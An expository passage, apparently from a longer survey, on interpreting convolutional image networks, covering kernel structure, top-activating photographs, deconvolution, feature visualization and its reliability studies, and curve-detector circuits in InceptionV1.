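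This agrees with the master key filters hypothesis in one respect, since networks trained on quite different images end up with similar kernels. But the kernels need not fall into a small set of types, because their coefficients could vary smoothly, without clusters, and still have the same distribution in two networks. Kernels of size 3×3 can also differ in fewer ways than 7×7 kernels, because they have only nine weights instead of 49.

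Ordinary kernels can be reduced to a few types. *Clustering Convolutional Kernels to Compress Deep Neural Networks* (Son, Nah and Lee, 2018) grouped the kernels of trained networks, replaced each kernel with the centre of its group, and then retrained the networks with the kernels in each group tied together. The method was meant to save storage, but it works only if much of the variety among kernels is unnecessary.

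There is also more order in ordinary filters than a random sample of their kernels suggests. *Rethinking Depthwise Separable Convolutions* (2020) compares the kernels within a single filter, for VGG-19, Inception v2 and ResNet-50. They often turn out to be scaled copies of one spatial "blueprint" $B_k$, so that $w_{k,c}(u,v)\approx a_{k,c}B_k(u,v)$. The filter's sum then becomes

$$z_k(i,j)\approx b_k+\sum_{u,v}B_k(u,v)\Big[\sum_c a_{k,c}\,x_c(si+u,\,sj+v)\Big].$$

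Such a filter mixes the channels and then applies one spatial kernel to the mixture. Part of its computation is therefore separable, but in the opposite order from a depthwise separable layer, which applies a spatial kernel to each channel before mixing them.

Other researchers have trained networks without learning any spatial kernels. Linse, Barth and Martinetz (2024), in *Convolutional Neural Networks Do Work with Pre-Defined Filters*, took every spatial kernel from a fixed pool of 16 and trained only the 1 × 1 combinations of their outputs. These networks still learned complex features that distinguish between classes. *Enhancing Generalization in Convolutional Neural Networks through Regularization* (2024) reports that fixed 3 × 3 edge and line kernels can improve accuracy when data are scarce. On four small datasets with closely similar classes, networks with these kernels were 5 to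 11 percentage points more accurate than networks with the same number of trainable weights. Neither study needed a trained model to choose its kernels, so part of the objection to the eight-filter experiment does not apply to them.

### What the spatial shapes leave to the channels

ConvNeXt V2 Tiny's depthwise kernels contain 6,624 × 49 = 324,576 weights, a little over 1 per cent of the network's 28 million parameters. If eight shapes can replace these kernels with almost no loss of accuracy, then two deep units will often have kernels of the same shape but respond to quite different things. Much of the difference must lie in the channels that the kernels filter and in the weights that mix those channels. For example, a left-minus-right kernel marks an edge when it filters a brightness channel, but it would mark the border of a furry region when it filters a channel that responds to fur.

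Mixing channels also produces spatial arrangements that no single kernel contains. Suppose one kernel shifts the output of an eye channel to one side, and another shifts the output of a snout channel to the other. A pointwise filter that adds the two results responds most when an eye and a snout lie side by side in the right order. Over many layers, these small arrangements can combine into large, specific layouts.

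*Depthwise Convolution is All You Need for Learning Multiple Visual Domains* (2019) applies Network Dissection, which compares where a unit activates with labelled regions of images, to a 26-layer ResNet with depthwise separable convolutions. In the deep layers examined, the outputs of depthwise steps matched objects and parts of objects, whereas the outputs of pointwise steps matched only textures. Even a generic depthwise kernel can produce a highly specific output, because the output also depends on the input channel, which already carries the mixing done by all the earlier layers. The difference between the two steps still suggests that spatial filtering helps outputs match objects, perhaps by joining scattered responses into a region of the right size.

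The weights of a deep depthwise kernel can show that a unit blurs, sharpens or compares neighbouring positions of a feature map. To find out whether that map represents fur, wheels or nothing we can name, we have to look at how the unit responds to images, or trace the mixing weights back through the layers to the pixels.

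## How can one find out what a deeper unit responds to?

One can print the 48 kernels of a filter in AlexNet's second layer as small grey pictures, but these show little about what the unit responds to in the image. A bright cell in the seventeenth picture only means that the unit's value rises when channel 17 is active at that position, and the picture doesn't show what channel 17 responds to.

Researchers have to study a deep unit through its responses to images, whether photographs, synthesized pictures or simple drawn shapes. Multiplying the weights of successive layers together into a single picture would work if the layers were linear, but which activations pass through the ReLU and max-pooling depends on the image.

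### The images that excite a unit most

The simplest method is to run the trained network on a large collection of photographs and look at the ones that activate the unit most. Each photograph produces a whole feature map, so the researcher has to reduce the map to one number, such as its mean or maximum, before ranking the photographs. In a 14 × 14 map, a single activation of 100 with zeros everywhere else has a mean of 0.51, while an activation of 1 at every position has a mean of 1. Ranking by the mean therefore favours images full of a weakly matching texture over images with a single strong match, and ranking by the maximum does the reverse. With the maximum, one can also crop each photograph to the receptive field at the position of the maximum, which removes the pixels that could not have affected that activation.

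The photographs are real inputs, so they contain no artefacts of the method, but things in photographs occur together. *Learned Features*, a textbook chapter, gives the example of a channel whose top images show a dog and a tennis ball. One can't tell from these images whether the channel responds to the dog, the ball or both. Looking at more photographs helps only if the collection also shows dogs and balls separately. Naming what the images have in common is a further step, done by a person or a program.

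The nine top-ranked images are also a tiny sample, 0.018 per cent of the 50,000 in ImageNet's validation set. Even if all nine show dogs' heads, the unit may still respond at 70 per cent of its maximum to thousands of photographs of rugs, and rugs might then account for most of its activity in ordinary use. The top images show what excites a unit most, which can differ from what it usually responds to. One can check for this difference by sampling images from further down the ranking.

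### Projecting an activation back to pixels

Zeiler and Fergus (2014), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, tried to isolate the part of each photograph that had caused the response. Their deconvolutional projection starts from one photograph and one strong activation. It sets every other activation in that layer to zero and works down to the pixels, repeating three steps for each layer:

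1. Unpool. On the way up, the program stores the position of the largest value in each pooling window. On the way down, it puts the value back in that position and fills the rest of the window with zeros. If a window held 2, 7 and 1, a value of 4 on the way down becomes 0, 4, 0.
2. Rectify. The program sets negative values to zero, because activations in the original network are never negative.
3. Filter. The program applies the layer's filters in transposed form, which means flipping each kernel horizontally and vertically. Each channel's value then adds a copy of its filter's weights, scaled by that value, to the layer below.

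The result is a coloured pattern that resembles a fragment of the photograph. The procedure is close to computing the gradient of the activation with respect to the pixels, but it treats the ReLU differently. Let $z$ be the value that entered a ReLU on the way up, and $r$ the value that arrives there on the way down. The two rules are

$$r_{\text{gradient}}=\begin{cases}r & z>0\\ 0 & z\le 0\end{cases}\qquad\qquad r_{\text{projection}}=\max(0,r).$$

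If $z=-2$ and $r=3$, the projection passes on 3, but the gradient passes on 0 because a small change to an inactive unit has no effect. Zeiler and Fergus also tried the gradient's rule and found that its pictures were much less clear. So the projection's clearer pictures don't show exactly what produced the activation.

They applied the method to a modified AlexNet, showing the nine strongest activations for a random selection of units in layers 2 to 5. The second layer responded to corners and other combinations of edges and colours, and the third to text and to textures such as mesh patterns. The fourth layer had units for dogs' faces and birds' legs, and the fifth had units for whole objects, such as keyboards and dogs, in varied poses. This roughly matches the hierarchy that LeCun, Bengio and Hinton summarized a year later. In their summary, however, the third layer detects groups of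 motifs that match parts of objects, and textures don't obviously fit that description.

The nine photographs that most strongly activated one fifth-layer unit seemed to have little in common, but their projections all showed the grass in the background. To test whether such projections are accurate, Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square across some photographs and recorded the activity of the strongest feature map in the top convolutional layer. The activity dropped sharply when the square covered the region that appeared in the projection.

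The pictures also helped Zeiler and Fergus improve AlexNet. They showed that the original network's first-layer filters had little coverage of medium-width patterns, and that the first layer's stride of 4 caused artefacts in the second layer. Zeiler and Fergus reduced the first layer's windows from 11 × 11 to 7 × 7 and its stride to 2. The share of validation images whose correct label was not among the network's five best guesses fell from 18.1 per cent in their copy of AlexNet to 16.5 per cent in the modified version.

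A projection explains one activation in one photograph, not the joint activity of a layer. It also uses pooling positions stored from that photograph, so it would partly resemble the photograph whatever the unit responded to. Confidence in related methods has since fallen. *Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) recounts that many saliency methods, which highlight the pixels behind a network's decision, failed simple sanity checks in 2018.

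### Synthesizing an image

Feature visualization creates an image from scratch instead of selecting or dissecting a photograph. The idea dates from 2009. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, developed the version that later studies have tested most. For a channel $k$ with $N$ positions, the objective is its mean activation:

$$A_k(x)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i,j}a_k(i,j;x),\qquad x^*=\arg\max_x A_k(x).$$

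The network's weights stay fixed. Starting from random noise, the program calculates how a small change to each pixel would affect $A_k$, and changes all the pixels a little in the direction that raises it:

$$x\leftarrow x+\eta\,\nabla_x A_k(x).$$

Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert repeat this for 2,560 steps, with an optimizer that adapts the step size $\eta$. The same procedure works for one position of a channel, a weighted combination of channels, or the score of a class.

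The same method can also find the image that lowers a unit's value most, provided one uses the value before the ReLU. *Learned Features* shows that in InceptionV1, wheels raise unit 484 of layer mixed4d most, while a pattern with something like eyes makes its value negative. The next layer receives zero for the eyes, as it does for anything else below the threshold. Such an image therefore shows what suppresses the unit, not a second thing that the unit detects.

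Without further constraints, the ascent produces noise full of fine, meaningless patterns that nonetheless excite the unit strongly. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert relate these to adversarial examples, images with small changes that make a network misclassify them. They do not fully understand the patterns, but strided convolutions and pooling seem to contribute by producing checkerboards in the gradient. Practical methods therefore add regularizers, which favour more natural images. Two common kinds are a penalty on differences between neighbouring pixels and a requirement that the image still work after small random changes $\tau$:

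$$\max_x\;\mathbb{E}_\tau\big[A_k(\tau(x))\big]-\lambda\sum_{i,j}\Big[(x_{i+1,j}-x_{i,j})^2+(x_{i,j+1}-x_{i,j})^2\Big].$$

The penalty suppresses real edges along with the noise. A jump in brightness from 0 to 1 between two neighbouring pixels adds 1 to the penalty, while the same change spread over ten equal steps adds only 10 × 0.1² = 0.1. *Feature Visualization* instead relies mainly on randomly shifting the image by up to 16 pixels, rotating it by up to 5 degrees and scaling it by up to 5 per cent. It also adjusts the strengths of waves of different widths rather than the values of single pixels, so fine patterns form more slowly.

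Other researchers restrict the search to images that a generative model, trained on photographs, can produce. These images look the most realistic, but it is hard to tell which features come from the unit and which from the generative model. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert describe a spectrum from unconstrained images, which avoid misleading correlations but have little connection to real inputs, to photographs, which contain all their usual correlations.

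Optimization usually finds only one way of exciting a unit. To find others, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert synthesize several images together and reward them for differing. For image $a$, they compute how strongly each pair of channels in a layer is active at the same positions,

$$G^{(a)}_{pq}=\sum_{i,j}a_p(i,j)\,a_q(i,j),$$

and add to the objective

$$C=-\sum_a\sum_{b\ne a}\cos\!\big(G^{(a)},G^{(b)}\big).$$

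The matrix $G$ comes from work on copying artistic style. It records which channels are active together but not where, so moving the same pattern to another part of the image does not count as diversity.

For unit 143 of InceptionV1's mixed4a, the single optimized image shows two eyes under downward curves, which suggests the top of a dog's head. The diverse images include some without eyes and one with upward curves, so the unit seems to respond mostly to fur texture. Photographs broadly support this interpretation, and those that strongly excite the unit include one of a spoon whose colour and texture resemble dog fur. The images for another unit, in mixed4e, show cats, foxes and cars. The diversity term can also mislead, because making the images differ sometimes adds unrelated details, such as eyes.

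A synthesized image that strongly excites a unit proves that the pattern in it is sufficient to do so, but not that the pattern is necessary or that it occurs in photographs.

### Tuning curves

Top photographs and optimized images both produce responses at the extreme end of a unit's range. Researchers can map the rest of the range with a tuning curve, a method from neurophysiology. They draw a series of simple stimuli that differ in one property, such as the orientation of a line, and plot the unit's response against that property.

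The left-to-right edge kernel discussed earlier is simple enough to calculate one by hand. Its weight in column $u$ is $u$, where $u$ is −1, 0 or 1. For the stimulus, take a patch in which brightness increases steadily in the direction $\theta$, with contrast $c$:

$$I(u,v)=c\,(u\cos\theta+v\sin\theta).$$

Multiplying by the weights and adding up the nine cells gives $6c\cos\theta$, so with a bias $b$ the response is

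$$a(\theta)=\max(0,\;6c\cos\theta+b).$$

With no bias, the response peaks at 0 degrees, falls to half its peak at 60 and reaches zero at 90. Doubling the contrast doubles the height of the curve but keeps its shape. With a bias of −3 and a contrast of 1, the curve is narrower, falling to half its peak at 41 degrees and to zero at 60. Raising the contrast to 2 widens the curve, moving these points to about 51 and 76 degrees. The best stimulus is the same in all these cases, so a picture of it cannot show how selective the unit is, or that its selectivity depends on contrast.

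There is no such formula for a deep unit, but one can measure its response curve by running the network on stimuli that differ only in the chosen property. Any change in the response is therefore due to that property. The curve also includes stimuli that don't activate the unit, whereas a gallery of strongly activating images omits them.

The drawback is that the researcher must already have a guess about what the unit detects. Curve detectors suit the method because orientation and curvature are obvious properties to vary, and the Circuits researchers applied it to those in InceptionV1. For a unit that responds to dogs' heads, a series of lines might produce no response, and it isn't clear what to vary instead. Even a clean tuning curve only covers the stimuli that the researcher drew. A unit with a sharp peak for one orientation of line could respond just as strongly to a texture that nobody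 tested.

### Can people predict a unit's response?

If pictures of a unit explain it, people who have seen them should be able to predict its response to a new image. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested this on InceptionV1 in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*. In each trial of the main experiment, participants saw nine images that strongly excited a unit and nine that produced its lowest activations. These images were either synthesized by the 2017 method or taken from ImageNet. Participants then chose which of two new photographs would excite the unit more, so guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time.

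Ten people familiar with convolutional networks did this for 45 units. They chose correctly in 82 per cent of trials with synthesized images and 92 per cent with photographs. Without reference images, their accuracy was close to chance. In a second experiment, with 80 units and 23 participants, 13 of them without expertise, accuracy was 72 per cent with synthesized images and 91 per cent with photographs. The experts did no better than the others. When participants saw only one strongly exciting reference image, accuracy fell to about 64 per cent with synthesized images and 73 per cent with photographs. Units that the researchers had picked for being easy to interpret were not significantly easier than random ones.

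These results support the idea that units are meaningful. People without any training in the subject could look at nine photographs and usually recognize a tenth. But the test was deliberately easy. All the photographs came from the 200 highest-ranked or 200 lowest-ranked of 50,000, the top and bottom 0.4 per cent. Noticing a colour or a texture may be enough to tell the two groups apart. Borowski and colleagues write that participants' correct answers often surprised them.

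Photographs may have had an unfair advantage, since the test images were also photographs. The researchers reply that people mainly want to explain how units behave on natural images. This is a fair defence of the test, but it doesn't settle whether synthesized images are better at separating causes from correlates, as their supporters claim.

Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues designed a task for that question in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021). They took a photograph that strongly excited a unit in InceptionV1 and made two copies, each with a 90 × 90 pixel square covered. They placed one square where it reduced the unit's activation most and the other where it reduced the activation least. Participants had to choose the copy that still excited the unit more, so chance was again 50 per cent. The experiment used 18 units, from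 two branches in each of nine layers, and involved 323 crowd workers and two of the researchers.

The crowd workers were right about 67 per cent of the time with synthesized reference images, and 66 to 67 per cent of the time with photographs, blurred photographs or a mixture of photographs and synthesized images. They were right 60 per cent of the time with no references. Two simple rules that ignore the unit, keeping the main object visible and covering the less varied patch, were each right 63 per cent of the time. The two researchers did only slightly better than the crowd.

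Synthesized images thus gave no measurable advantage on the task that should have suited them best. The task is limited because its square covers about a sixth of a 224 × 224 image, which is too large to isolate an eye from the rest of a face. Accuracy tended to be higher when the two copies differed more in activation, so some of the difficulty came from the trials rather than the pictures. Still, no type of picture raised accuracy more than a few percentage points above the simple rules.

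### From extreme responses to ordinary ones

InceptionV1 dates from 2014, and newer networks might have clearer units because they have more channels and so might have less need to put several features on one axis. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) repeated the 2020 task with nine models and 767 units. The models ranged from InceptionV1, with 6.8 million parameters, to a ConvNeXt with 89 million. Two were vision transformers, which are not convolutional, and some were trained on 400 million images instead of about a million. More than 1,900 crowd workers gave about 76,000 responses that passed the quality checks.

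With photographs as references, participants were about 80 per cent accurate for all the models, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Most differences between models were not statistically significant, and accuracy was slightly lower for ConvNeXt and the vision transformers than for InceptionV1. Synthesized images helped less than photographs for every model they could be made for. Neither larger models nor larger datasets made single units easier to understand. The scores are not directly comparable with those from 2020, because the participants and units differed.

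The researchers then repeated the task for two of the models, ResNet-50 and a version of it trained on image captions, with less extreme test photographs. These came from around the 99th percentile of the unit's activations, and later the 95th and 85th. A photograph at the 99th percentile activates the unit more than 99% of photographs do. Accuracy fell sharply even at the 99th percentile, and with synthesized references it was close to chance. Units that were easy in the original task were not necessarily easy in this version.

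This is direct evidence that knowing what excites a unit most can leave its ordinary behaviour unexplained. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel considered whether the less extreme photographs might belong to a different mode of the unit's activity, which would make the harder task unfair. They found that each unit's activations formed a single smooth distribution, without a separate peak at the top. A unit could still respond to different things at different levels of activation. For example, it could respond most to dogs' heads and moderately to rugs, and the two groups could overlap enough to form one smooth curve.

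A row of nine images therefore supports the claims about curve, fur and dog-head detectors only for strong activations. Extending those claims to the whole range of activations requires photographs from across that range or a tuning curve.

### Visualizations that mislead

Geirhos and colleagues asked whether someone could alter a network so that its visualizations mislead while its behaviour on photographs stays the same. They took InceptionV1 and trained a small classifier $E$ to output 1 for photographs and 0 for images that occur during feature visualization. This is easy, because visualization starts with noise and never produces anything like a photograph. Let $F$ be a unit that responds to feathers and $D$ one that responds to donuts. With a large constant $k$, three added units compute

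$$B=\max(0,\,D-kE),\qquad C=\max(0,\,F-k(1-E)),\qquad A=B+C.$$

For a photograph, $E=1$, so $B$ is zero and $A$ equals $F$. During visualization, $E=0$, so $C$ is zero and $A$ equals $D$. Unit $A$ responds to feathers in photographs, but its visualization shows a donut. Altering every unit in the last layer like this only reduced the network's accuracy from 69.1 to 68.7 per cent. Replacing $D$ with a hard-coded filter could make the visualizations show the Mona Lisa.

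A second method needs no classifier. Geirhos and colleagues added a term to each unit in one layer of ResNet-50. The term stays at zero until the unit's activation exceeds anything that photographs produce. Feature visualization pushes activations far past that level, so the added term determines the resulting image. All 512 units in the layer then had nearly identical visualizations, and the network's accuracy did not change.

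People who train their own networks don't have to worry about such tricks, and the researchers say that the scenario may rarely be plausible, though it would matter to an outside auditor who relied on visualizations. But the ResNet-50 trick also exploits the fact that, even in the unaltered network, optimized images excite units much more than any photograph does. They show how a unit behaves at activations it never reaches in normal use.

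To look for a similar problem in an unaltered InceptionV1, the researchers compared how photographs and visualizations activate its layers. They visualized units in the last layer because each stands for a known class. At every earlier layer, they calculated the rank correlation between the activations for a class's photographs and those for its visualization. They rescaled the result so that 1 was the similarity between two photographs of the same class and 0 was the similarity between photographs of different classes. The value was roughly zero through the first two thirds of the layers, which means that a visualization of a cat was about as similar to photographs of cats as photographs of pizza were. It rose only in the last third.

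Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualization does not explain how the network processes natural images. Differences in early layers are weak evidence for this, since a visualization in strange colours can still show a cat. Low similarity in the middle layers, whose units respond to parts and complex shapes, is stronger evidence. But the comparison is biased, because photographs of the same class often share a background, such as the sky behind aeroplanes, which raises the similarity between them. A visualization that left out the sky would score lower, even though supporters of the method want it to leave out such backgrounds. Missing backgrounds seem unlikely to explain a similarity near zero, but they could explain part of the gap. The experiment also examined only visualizations of classes, so the result could differ for a unit in the middle of the network that responds to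 curves or fur.

### What the impossibility proof assumes

Geirhos and colleagues also prove that feature visualization cannot be reliable in general. They treat a unit as a function $f$ that takes an image with pixel values between 0 and 1 and returns a number between 0 and 1. The user receives the images with the highest and lowest activations, along with those two activations, and must predict $f(x)$ for any image $x$. The score is the largest error over all images.

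Guessing halfway between the highest and lowest values guarantees an error of at most half the range. The theorem states that, for neural networks in general, no method using the four items can guarantee a smaller error. This also holds for trained networks, and for functions that are piecewise linear or that only increase. The user also can't always tell whether $f(x)$ is closer to the maximum or the minimum.

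Two functions of one pixel, each of which a small ReLU network can compute, show why. Suppose $f$ rises slowly from 0 to 0.02 as the pixel goes from 0 to 0.99, and then steeply to 1. Suppose $g$ rises steeply from 0 to 0.98 as the pixel goes from 0 to 0.01, and then slowly to 1. Both functions have a minimum of 0 at pixel value 0 and a maximum of 1 at pixel value 1, so the user receives the same information about each. But at a pixel value of 0.5, $f$ is about 0.01 and $g$ is about 0.99.

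The proof covers even linear functions of two or more pixels. This is consistent with the earlier result that a first-layer filter is a picture of its best patch, because the two results allow different inputs. Suppose one filter has weights (1, 0.01) and another has (0.01, 1). If each pixel can range from 0 to 1, both filters respond most to (1, 1), with a value of 1.01, and least to (0, 0), so the extremes reveal only the signs of the weights. Yet the filters respond very differently to (1, 0), with values of 1 and 0.01. If we instead compare inputs of equal norm, each filter's best input is proportional to its weights and so reveals their relative sizes as well as their signs. The impossibility result for linear filters therefore depends on the constraint, but changing the constraint doesn't avoid it so easily for units behind several ReLUs.

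Two further assumptions limit what the theorem means in practice. The first is that the user sees only the extremes, with no diverse set of visualizations, no photographs and no knowledge of the weights. The second is that predictions must succeed for every function in a class and every image, so one badly behaved function makes the whole class fail, and one badly predicted image, even pure noise, makes a function fail. It doesn't follow that typical units are badly behaved, and if they were, it would be surprising that the participants in 2020 did much better than chance with synthesized images. But the near-chance results at the 99th percentile suggest that the lack of information about everything between the extremes, which is the problem in the theorem, still affects real units.

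### Combining the evidence, and newer visualizations

Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, who support feature visualization, wrote in 2017 that "by itself, feature visualization will never give a completely satisfactory understanding", and proposed combining it with other tools. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) took a similar position. Borowski and colleagues describe this approach as that of a natural science, in which researchers study a network extensively and make empirical claims that stand until falsified. On this view, they use a visualization to form a hypothesis, then test it with photographs, drawn stimuli and the weights.

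This reply answers much of the critique. Anyone who checked the unit's top photographs in the altered network would see feathers and have reason to doubt the synthesized donut. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using visualizations to explore rather than to confirm, and always together with other methods such as dataset examples. But they add that others have shown how to manipulate top photographs too. And in the 2021 experiment, people who saw both photographs and synthesized images did no better than people who saw only one kind. The reply is strongest when the additional evidence is of a different type, such as a tuning curve or an analysis of the weights, neither of which the experiments with human subjects tested.

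Another response is to make better pictures. *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) synthesizes an image whose activations in several layers have the same distribution as those of reference photographs, instead of maximizing the unit's activation. For a unit inside the network, the references are the patches that activate it most.

The method compares two distributions by matching values of the same rank. Suppose a channel has the values 0, 0, 5 and 1 at four positions in a reference, and 0.2, 3, 0.1 and 0.5 in the current image. The largest current value gets the largest reference value as its target, and so on, so the targets are 0, 5, 0 and 1. The program then changes the pixels to reduce the squared differences between the current values and their targets. An image full of repeated dog snouts would have too many high activations, so the method discourages the repetition typical of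 older visualizations. Matching by rank ignores where each value occurred in the reference, which may be why the method, like competing methods, has difficulty with complex spatial arrangements.

Matching alone would also copy backgrounds. If the top patches for a unit that responds to animals' ears also contain grass, channels for grass will be active too. The method therefore multiplies each activation by a relevance score, which estimates how much that activation contributed to the target unit. The scores come from layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the unit's activation back through the network and divides it among the earlier activations.

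Görgün and colleagues tested the images with 58 people. In one part, participants rated from 1 to 5 how well an image of a class fitted the class's name. In another, they rated how well an image of an inner unit fitted the patches that excited it most. In the last part, they described an image of a class in their own words, and a language model measured how close the description was to the true name. VITAL did better than the older methods in all three parts. In the last part, its median similarity score was more than 0.2 higher. Its weakest images scored about 0.5, while the weakest images from the other methods scored about 0.25.

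An automatic test gave a similar result. CLIP, a separate network that matches images to text, recognized the class in 67 per cent of VITAL's images for ResNet-50, compared with 69 per cent of real photographs and 7 per cent of images made with the 2017 method. For a ConvNeXt, the figure for the 2017 method was only 3 per cent. Some of the poor human results with synthesized images may therefore be due to the particular method used to make them, especially for newer networks.

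But the ratings measure something different from the earlier experiments. VITAL builds its image of an inner unit to resemble the patches that excite the unit most, and participants judged whether it resembled such patches. A high rating shows that the image summarizes those patches well, but not that a person could use it to predict the unit's response to a covered photograph, or to one at the 99th percentile. A second user study, in which participants chose between options, also favoured VITAL, but Görgün and colleagues describe its task as similar to the rating of inner units. VITAL also moves feature visualization closer to the photographic end of the spectrum. If the top patches all contain a dog and a ball, only the relevance scores can separate the dog from the ball, so the image is as trustworthy as those scores.

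## How does a network build curve and object detectors from edges?

Once experiments have shown that a channel responds to, for example, vertical lines, a researcher can interpret the kernels that the next layer applies to it. A large positive weight in a kernel's top row means that a vertical line above the centre raises the next unit's value. *Visualizing Weights* (Voss, Cammarata and colleagues, 2021) compares this work to reverse-engineering a compiled program, where an engineer has to name the stored values before the instructions make sense. The paper uses a synthesized image as each unit's name.

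A circuit is a set of features in successive layers, together with the weights that connect them. One of the most closely studied circuits in an image classifier leads from the edge filters of InceptionV1 to ten curve units in its fifth layer, mixed3b. Few researchers doubt that networks contain edge detectors, but many doubt the reports of units for ears or faces. Curve detectors lie between these two cases. Curves are also easy to draw, and the curve units are only a few layers from the pixels, so researchers can trace the weights all the way back.

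### Lines, tiny curves and full curves

InceptionV1's first two layers detect edges. The second, conv2d1, uses 1 × 1 windows, so it can only combine edge filters at a single position. The third, conv2d2, uses 3 × 3 windows and is the first layer that can combine edges from neighboring positions. About a quarter of its 192 units respond best to one long line. Others respond to tiny curves, corners or diverging lines, and one responds to a tiny circle. The curves are made of short edge segments whose angle changes slightly from one position to the next.

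The windows and strides limit how large these shapes can be:

| Layer | Largest receptive field (pixels) | Units on the way to curves |
|---|---|---|
| conv2d0 | 7 | Edges with a given dark side |
| conv2d1 | 11 | Edges with either side dark |
| conv2d2 | 19 | Lines, corners, tiny curves |
| mixed3a | 59 | Curves, with a weak response to the opposite curve |
| mixed3b | 91 | Curves without that second response |

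In conv2d2 and mixed3a, a curve unit also responds weakly to its preferred curve rotated by 180 degrees. The Circuits researchers call this weak response an echo, and it is gone by mixed3b. Curve units in mixed3b respond to curves with a radius of around 60 pixels but tolerate a wide range of sizes. Some conv2d2 units respond best to several nested curves of increasing radius, which may explain this tolerance.

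One layer later, in mixed4a, it is harder to tell whether a unit detects a shape or an object. Unit 406 appears to detect upward-facing curves, but it also responds unexpectedly at two other angles. The photographs that activate it show the tops of cups and pans seen at a slant, so it is better described as a detector of tilted circles in three dimensions.

### What activates unit 3b:379

Of the ten curve units in mixed3b, the researchers examined unit 379 (3b:379) in the most detail. Its value before the ReLU averages about −200 over ImageNet and is positive in only 11 per cent of cases. The positive values follow an exponential distribution, so strong activations are very rare.

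The researchers sampled photographs at every level of activation. Curves at the unit's best angle produced the highest activations. Curves that were too flat, slightly rotated or otherwise imperfect produced weakly positive activations. Values near zero came mostly from straight lines and images without arcs, and the most negative values came from curves more than 45 degrees away from the best angle.

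One of the researchers then sorted more than 800 images by hand without seeing how strongly each one activated the unit. The sample contained a fixed number of images from each band of activation 100 units wide. He used four groups:

- curves, which had a similar orientation to the unit's synthesized image and crossed most of the picture;
- imperfect curves, which had at least one significant defect, such as an angle that interrupted the arc;
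- unrelated images, which had no curve;
- opposing curves, which were more than 45 degrees off.

The groups separated cleanly by activation. Still, many images that activated the unit were in neither of the first two groups. To find out why, the researchers calculated how much each channel of mixed3a contributed to the unit's value. For adjacent layers, each contribution is an activation multiplied by a weight, because the value before the ReLU is a weighted sum. They synthesized an image for that combination of channels, and in many cases it contained a faint curve that the labeller had missed. After looking at hundreds of curves, he had begun to see afterimages and could no longer tell whether the faint ones were real. The researchers suggest that the unit is "superhuman" in such cases.

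That inference is a bit hasty, because the mixed3a channels with large weights to 3b:379 are mostly curve and line units. A picture synthesized from them would contain a curve even if they had activated in error. The method is more convincing as a check on coincidences. Many of the photographs that activate the unit most are of clocks, but the contributions come from the curves in them, so the unit isn't a clock detector.

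Sampling equally from each band also hides how rare the strong activations are. If every image in ImageNet counts once, most of the images that qualify as curves activate the unit weakly or not at all. The researchers put this down at least partly to labelling errors and to the rarity of clear curves, since even a small error rate among the enormous number of weakly activating images produces many false "curves". They propose a different measure, the contribution to the unit's expected activation,

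$$\mathbb{E}[a]=\int_0^\infty a\,p(a)\,da ,$$

in which an activation of 200 counts twice as much as one of 100. For an exponential distribution with mean $\mu$, activations above $3\mu$ are only 5 per cent of all firings but supply 20 per cent of the total. By this measure, curves and imperfect curves account for 55 per cent of what 3b:379 passes on to later layers.

The remaining 45 per cent comes from images labelled as unrelated or opposing. The researchers attribute it to labelling errors and to noisy images that make the unit misfire. This is plausible, but the figure alone would also fit a unit with a second, weaker function. Curves account for the largest share of the unit's ordinary activity, but a smaller share than the photographs that activate it most strongly suggest.

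### Drawn curves and small changes

ImageNet doesn't label the radius or angle of the curves in its photographs, so the researchers drew their own curves, varying orientation and curvature. These drawings raised the activation of unit 3b:379 up to 24 standard deviations above its average over the dataset. Changing the colour or fill made little difference.

The responses form a triangle when plotted against orientation and curvature. A strongly bent arc contains many orientations, so the unit responds to it over a wide range of rotations, but it responds to a nearly straight arc only within a narrow range. Angles made of two straight lines also activated the unit when either line matched the tangent of its best curve, and activated it most when both came close. Rounding the angle into an arc raised the response at each step. The unit evidently responds partially to pieces of a curve, which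 explains why edges can activate it weakly without being a separate thing that it detects.

The edges of the triangle are ragged. Changes in orientation or curvature too small for a person to notice can shift the activation by several standard deviations. The researchers see the same fragility as early as the edge units of conv2d1, and they expect it to be worse when all the pixels vary instead of just these two properties. So 3b:379 detects curves on average over similar drawings, but it can fail on a particular one.

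Rotating a photograph that activates one curve unit gradually lowers that unit's response and raises the response of the next unit in the family. Plotted against angle, each unit's response is bell-shaped, with its peak at the angle the unit responds to most strongly. Together, the units cover all orientations except for some gaps, which matter for whether a feature is a single unit or a direction in activation space.

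The units also respond slightly more when short lines stick out at right angles from the curve, like the teeth of a comb, though no test was designed to find this. The preference could be useful and learned from photographs, since wheels have spokes and clocks have marks around the rim. It could also be a by-product of how the earlier layers detect lines. The researchers list several explanations and favour none. The same preference appears in networks trained on photographs of places.

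### A corner from two edge channels

An invented example shows how a convolution can assemble a shape. Let channel $H$ have the value 1 wherever there is a horizontal edge and let $V$ do the same for vertical edges. The target is a top-left corner, with one edge running right from the centre and another running down. Take the two kernels

$$w_H=\begin{pmatrix}0&0&0\\-1&0&1\\0&0&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad
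w_V=\begin{pmatrix}0&-1&0\\0&0&0\\0&1&0\end{pmatrix}$$

and a bias of −1. For the corner, $H$ is 1 on the right and $V$ is 1 below, so the unit's value is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. Other arrangements of the same edges give nothing:

| Pattern | From $H$ | From $V$ | With bias | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-left corner | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Long horizontal edge | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Horizontal edge that starts at the centre | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
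| Cross | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Top-right corner | −1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Bottom-right corner | −1 | −1 | −3 | 0 |

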